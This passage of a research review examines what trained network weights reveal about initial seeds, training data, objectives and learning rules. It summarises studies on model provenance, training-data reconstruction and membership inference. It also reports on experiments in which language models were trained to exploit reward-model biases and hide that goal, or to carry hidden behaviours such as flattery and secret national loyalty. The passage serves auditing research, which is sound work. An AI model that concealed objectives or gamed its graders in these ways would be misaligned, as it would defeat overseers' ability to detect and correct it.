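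We can conclude from these final weights that u was ahead at the start, but not by how much. Starting values of 0.055 and 0.0524, which give u half the percentage lead, would have led to the same result. In the modular addition networks, a frequency's early strength only makes it more likely to survive, so we can be less sure that the surviving frequencies started out strong. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies from 56, so learning which five survived provides at most about 22 bits of information on average, less than it takes to store one starting weight.

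### Testing for a shared start

We can often tell whether two networks have a common starting point without knowing what it was. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed tests for this in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, using the fact that the order of a layer's hidden units is arbitrary. Unit 7 in one network will probably resemble unit 7 in another if one network is a modified copy of the other, but there is no reason for it to if the two started from independent random weights.

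The test pairs each unit in the first network with one in the second so that total similarity is as high as possible, then checks how closely the pairs follow the original order. If the networks are independent, every order is equally likely, so three units would all pair with the same-numbered units one time in six, and ten units about one time in 3.6 million. Layers in language models have thousands of units. Because every order is equally likely, the test can give an exact p-value, the probability that independent networks would agree at least this well, without retraining a model.

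Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. The tests identified all 69 related pairs, and the p-values from the two most sensitive tests were too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, was derived from Llama 2 through 750 billion tokens of further training. They also trained two models from different random starts on the same data in different orders. The p-values for this pair were not unusually small at any checkpoint up to 18 billion tokens, so similar training alone didn't put the units in the same order.

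Someone who wants to hide a copy can defeat this test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues' second test therefore pairs the units twice, using two different sets of activations in the same layer, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling affects both pairings equally, so it doesn't change whether they agree. This test doesn't give exact p-values, but it separated related from unrelated models. It could also identify which layers of a larger Llama model Meta had used to make a smaller one.

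In all 69 related pairs, the shared starting point was a trained model. A shared trained model is much easier to detect than shared random weights, because pretraining has already given the two models most of their structure. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, looked for traces of the random start itself. They gave untrained transformers random sequences of tokens and recorded which token each model predicted next. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, one seed produced the same prediction for 6.35 per cent of the longest sequences, and another seed produced a different token for 10.2 per cent. If predictions were spread evenly over the roughly 50,000 possible tokens, each would account for 0.002 per cent. The effect was far weaker in a small Llama-style model, where no token exceeded 0.09 per cent.

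Li and colleagues then trained a small model on a large collection of web text and compared its responses to random input before and after training. They focused on the 50 dimensions of the last hidden layer that had been most active before training. The correlations were weak, but on average they stayed higher than the correlations with a model that had started from another seed. They based a test, SeedPrint, on this difference and report that it can distinguish models that differ only in their seed, even after extensive training.

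Such tests can detect very faint traces because they combine evidence from many weights. Suppose the final values of 262,144 weights, as many as in the marked matrix, have a correlation of only 0.02 with their starting values. If the weights are independent, a correlation this large would arise by chance less than once in a billion billion cases. Yet the final value of any one weight would account for only 0.04 per cent of the variation in its starting value, so estimating one from the other would be hardly better than guessing.

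A test also needs only to compare two candidates, while reconstruction has to pick out one set of weights from all the possible ones. Reconstruction becomes feasible when other information narrows the choice. In 2024 Eliahu Horwitz, Jonathan Kahana and Yedid Hoshen recovered the weights of pretrained models from several fine-tuned versions of each. Their method works because a popular form of fine-tuning changes each weight matrix by adding only a few rank-one matrices, so the versions all share the original matrix.

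Random starting weights may be easier to narrow down than they appear, because a computer generates them from a seed. If the seed is a 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities. An investigator with the developer's initialisation code could in principle generate the starting weights for each seed and test them against the finished network. The test would have to be very strict, because about 43 million wrong seeds would pass at the threshold Li and colleagues use, a p-value below 0.01. If only one seed passed a strict enough test, the investigator would know every starting weight exactly, including those that left no trace in the finished network.

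## What the finished network reveals about its data, objective and learning rule

The final weights of a layer trained by plain gradient descent are its starting weights plus the rank-one pieces that the training examples added. Each piece includes the input that the layer received. But the final weights give only the total, and different pieces can add up to the same total, just as 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both equal 6. Recovering the data therefore requires knowing something more about the sum.

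### Recovering training images from small classifiers

For some networks that sort inputs into two classes, mathematicians have worked out what that something is. Such a network has a single output f(x), positive for one class and negative for the other. Once it classifies every training example correctly, further training mostly makes the weights larger, and their relative sizes settle down. For a broad family of ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, the weights θ, suitably scaled, approach a solution of

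θ = λ₁y₁∇f(x₁) + λ₂y₂∇f(x₂) + … + λₙyₙ∇f(xₙ).

Here xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its class (1 or −1), and ∇f(xᵢ) gives the rate at which the network's output on xᵢ changes with each weight. Each λᵢ is at least zero, and it is positive only if xᵢ is on the margin, meaning no training example has an output closer to zero.

In the simplest case, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the gradient ∇f(x) with respect to the weights is x. Suppose the positive class contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the negative class contains (−3, −3). Training turns the weights towards (1, 1), which is the sum of the two positive examples. With weights (1, 1), the outputs are 1, 1 and −6, so the negative example isn't on the margin and doesn't contribute to the final direction.

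In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) used only a network's weights to search for inputs that satisfy this equation. One network was trained on 500 small colour images to tell animals from vehicles. Each of its roughly 4.1 million weights gives one equation, and the images contain about 1.5 million unknown numbers. The search recovered dozens of the images, slightly noisy but recognisable as particular training examples. As the theory predicts, the good reconstructions were of images on the margin. Larger training sets made reconstruction harder.

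The researchers ran the search 100 times, which produced 100,000 candidate images, and picked the best by comparing them with the real training images. An outsider would have to recognise the good ones without that comparison.

They also gave the search the allowed range of pixel values, which matters a great deal. In the two-weight example, the final direction (1, 1) would have been the same if the positive class had contained only (½, ½), or if it had contained (10.5, −9.5) and (−9.5, 10.5). An investigator who knows that positive examples contain only numbers between 0 and 1 can rule out the last pair, but not (½, ½). Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that two-layer ReLU networks have the same problem. If the training examples leave some direction of the input space unused, infinitely many other training sets satisfy the equation, some arbitrarily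 far from the real one. When the researchers secretly added a constant to every pixel before training, the reconstructions got worse, and with a large constant they failed completely.

Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their reconstructions, whereas Refael and colleagues conclude that it makes training data harder to reconstruct, because false solutions can then lie further from the real data. They could both be right, since Haim and colleagues used the known range of pixel values in their search, while Refael and colleagues' theorem assumes no such knowledge.

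*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes and to other losses. But according to *ImpMIA* (2025), these reconstructions still work only for training sets of up to a few thousand examples, and mostly for simple networks. *ImpMIA* uses the equation for the easier task of deciding which examples from a given pool were in the training set.

### Why single documents are hard to detect in language models

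Researchers call this easier task membership inference. Language models tend to give higher probabilities to text they trained on, but also to text that is easy to predict. To tell the two apart, an investigator would like to know what probability the same model would give the text if it had been trained without that text.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, nearly measured this. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they chose one at random to include in the training data. They used the institute's original run, which had otherwise identical data, as the reference.

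Their main results concern 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, with one document in each pair included in training, once. On average, inclusion raised the probability of each token by about 2 per cent. In 85 per cent of pairs, the included document gained more than its partner. But a single threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the excluded documents caught only 3.8 per cent of the included ones. A refined score caught 8.8 per cent. If only one candidate in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99 per cent of the documents flagged by the simpler score would be false alarms.

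Similar documents leave similar traces in a network. ArXiv papers that the model had never seen became about 4 per cent more probable per token, apparently because it had trained on other arXiv papers. Including a paper in the training data added only about another 2 per cent. Later training also overwrites earlier traces. Documents from the first sixth of the run kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect. Repetition has the opposite effect, as the results for arXiv papers show.

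| Times in the training data | Average rise in probability per token | Caught, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 4% | 14% |
| 4 | 8% | 41% |
| 8 | 17% | 79% |

The detection rates for repeated papers are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. Short, formulaic texts were also easier to detect. The simpler score detected 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange when each type of document had its own threshold.

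A collection of documents is much easier to detect in the training data than a single document. With 13 matched pairs, the chance of detection was 80 per cent at a significance level of 5 per cent. That test used a better reference model than anyone has outside an experiment, but a model retrained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well, with 14 pairs. Using an earlier public checkpoint as the reference raised the number to 87. In each case the investigator must already have the documents, as well as comparable ones known not to have been in the training data.

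Better reference models alone probably won't make it possible to tell reliably whether a single document was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Under ordinary training conditions, a randomly chosen training example scored higher than a randomly chosen example from outside the training data less than 70 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. Correctly identifying a training example also did not mean that its text could be recovered. Of the 1,000 examples that Hayes and colleagues rated most likely to be training data, 713 were, but they estimated that getting the model to reproduce even the easiest of these would take about 230,000 attempts.

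Fine-tuning on a small dataset leaves clearer traces. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) detected 14 per cent of fine-tuning examples at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, while earlier methods detected 1.8 per cent at the same rate. Ilić and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning, which is public for many open-weight models.

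### Traces of the order of training

If later examples leave stronger traces, a finished model should contain some information about the order of its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to test whether one model derives from another. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment scraped and written over with the older writing still faintly visible.

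Their test takes a sample of the original model's training texts and checks whether the suspect model gives higher probabilities to those that came later in training. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model's probabilities should not correlate with that order. The correlations are usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, but the sample can be very large. With a million texts, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero, and one that large would occur by chance less than once in 10²² tries.

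Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models without using their weights. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the Pythia exceptions had lost much of their original ability during fine-tuning. In one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens.

The test also showed that the documentation of one Pythia model seems to be wrong. It says that duplicates were removed from the training data, but the model's probabilities follow the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The test can correct a false account like this only if someone has a record of the true order, because it can't reconstruct that order from the model alone.

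In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on facts about 16,000 famous people, replacing each name with a random code so that the model couldn't connect the code with anything it already knew. They divided the people into six groups and trained the model on one group after another. They then asked the model about the codes in a form it hadn't seen in fine-tuning and averaged its activations for each group. The six averages lay in training order along one direction in activation space.

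A simple classifier, trained on some of the people from the first and last groups, assigned the remaining people to the right group more than 90 per cent of the time. Adjacent groups were harder to tell apart. After 30 more passes through all the data in shuffled order, accuracy for the first and last groups fell to about 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

However, training again on an earlier group moved it to the recent end of the direction, and training on a group for longer also moved it that way to some extent. An investigator could therefore mistake a group that the model trained on early and at length for one it trained on later and briefly. The classifier also has to learn from people whose group is already known. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found roughly the same direction in separate runs that started from the same pretrained model. They suggest using it to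 study the order of pretraining data, but haven't tried this.

### Objectives that fit the same behaviour

"Objective" can mean the loss that training reduced or the goal that the trained network's behaviour seems to serve. The finished network may not be enough to identify either.

Suppose a one-weight network always receives the input 1 and has three training examples, whose correct outputs are 2, 4 and 12. The best weight is the mean, 6, if the loss is the squared error, and the median, 4, if it is the absolute error. An investigator who knows the data can therefore tell the two losses apart from the final weight. Without the data, a weight of 6 is compatible with both losses, because the correct outputs might all have been 6.

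Most research on inferring goals from behaviour is in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to choose actions that earn a high reward. Suppose a machine can serve tea or coffee and always serves tea. Rewards of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee would explain this, but so would 100 and 0, or 5 and 4.

A machine that sometimes serves coffee reveals a little more. A common model of such choices is

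P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_tea − r_coffee))),

where r stands for reward and β for how consistently the machine follows it. If it serves tea 88 per cent of the time, β(r_tea − r_coffee) is about 2. The rewards could be 2 and 0 with β = 1, or 7 and 5 with β = 1, or 20 and 0 with β = 0.1. Watching the machine for longer would make the figure of 88 per cent more precise, but would never separate these explanations. If β may be negative, so that the machine tends to choose what it values less, coffee could even have the higher reward.

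Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out this ambiguity for several kinds of data, including demonstrations by an expert and comparisons between sequences of actions, and examined when it matters. It doesn't matter for predicting whether the machine will serve tea or coffee, because rewards of 5 for tea and 4 for coffee lead to the same choice as rewards of 5 and 1. It does matter if the machine must instead choose between certainly serving coffee and tossing a coin to serve either tea or nothing, where serving nothing earns 0. The coin toss is worth 2.5 on average, so coffee is the better choice under the first set of rewards and the coin toss is better under the second.

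### Searching for a hidden objective

An investigator with access to the network's internals or training data has more evidence than behaviour alone. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested what difference this access makes. They trained a language model to please reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, by exploiting their supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model first trained on documents describing 52 such biases, then learned to exploit most of them. It also exploited some it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits. The researchers then trained it not to reveal this goal.

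Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, knowing only that it had been trained to behave in some worrying way. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. No team had the weights without the data, so the exercise doesn't show how well anyone could have done with the weights alone.

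*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify the hidden behaviours of 56 models without their training data. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The agent investigated each model with various tools and could make ten guesses. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which had another AI model write many varied openings for the model under study to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little, and tools that read or changed the activations generally did worse than the best tools that used only inputs and outputs.

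The agent in these tests was fairly weak, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to make good use of evidence from its tools. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the activations contain. They also concern behaviours more than objectives. A model that flatters people might be seeking approval or repeating a habit, and the agent could succeed without identifying which.

The same hidden behaviour can also be easier or harder to find depending on how the researchers implanted it. The best tool worked 86.6 per cent of the time on one set of models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but was much less useful for models trained on example conversations.

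### Identifying the learning rule

The final weights can also depend on the learning rule. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starts with both weights at zero, and trains on one example, with input (2, 1) and target 5. Gradient descent changes the two weights in the ratio 2:1 and ends at (2, 1). The simplified version of Adam from the previous section, which moves all weights at the same speed, ends at about (1.67, 1.67). An investigator who knows the starting weights and the data can tell which rule produced the result. But gradient descent would also have ended at (1.67, 1.67) if it had started from about (−0.33, 0.67), so the investigator can't identify the rule from the final weights and the data alone.

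In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020), Aran Nayebi, Sanjana Srivastava, Surya Ganguli and Daniel Yamins used a statistical approach to study what neuroscientists would have to measure to find out how brains learn. As stand-ins for brains, they trained about a thousand artificial networks, each with one of four learning rules, and varied the architecture, task and training settings. Two of the rules were Adam and gradient descent with momentum. The other two, which some researchers consider more plausible for brains, send error signals backwards through separate connections instead of reusing the forward weights.

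Classifiers were trained to identify a network's learning rule from summary statistics recorded during its training, such as the average size and spread of a layer's weights or activations. They did far better than chance, even on architectures they hadn't trained on. Activations were more reliable than weights when the measurements were noisy or covered only some of the units.

This success depended on observing the networks as they learned. The classifiers worked well with only a few measurements spread across training, but less well with measurements from one short stretch. Nayebi and colleagues' results therefore don't show that anyone can identify a learning rule from a finished network alone. Their method also requires many training runs with known rules as examples, and it can choose only among those rules.

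### The recipe as an explanation

Someone who knows the training process may not need to recover anything from the weights. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019) that the process is also the better explanation. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can specify a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights that may have no short description. If understanding requires an account compact enough for a person to grasp, they suggest looking for that account in the architecture, the objective and the learning rule. They recommend the same approach for brains.

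Banaei and colleagues compared two of the Allen Institute's language models, which were trained on the same data in different orders. On text that neither model had trained on, the average difference in log-probability per token was only 0.0001, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. The training recipe evidently determined most of what these two models predicted, but both runs started from the same pretrained checkpoint, which must account for much of the agreement.

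The main objection is that a network's architecture, objective and learning rule don't determine what it learns without the data. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." For example, Sheshadri and colleagues used the same architecture and the same few training methods for all 14 hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*. One model flatters its users and another secretly favours a country because they were fine-tuned on different data.

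Adding the data to the recipe would answer this objection, but the recipe would no longer be compact. The standard training set for image classifiers like ResNet-50 is well over 100 gigabytes, while the trained weights are about 0.1 gigabytes. Even with a complete recipe, including the data and the seed, we would have to run it to find out what the network had learned, and we would then have the same weights to interpret.
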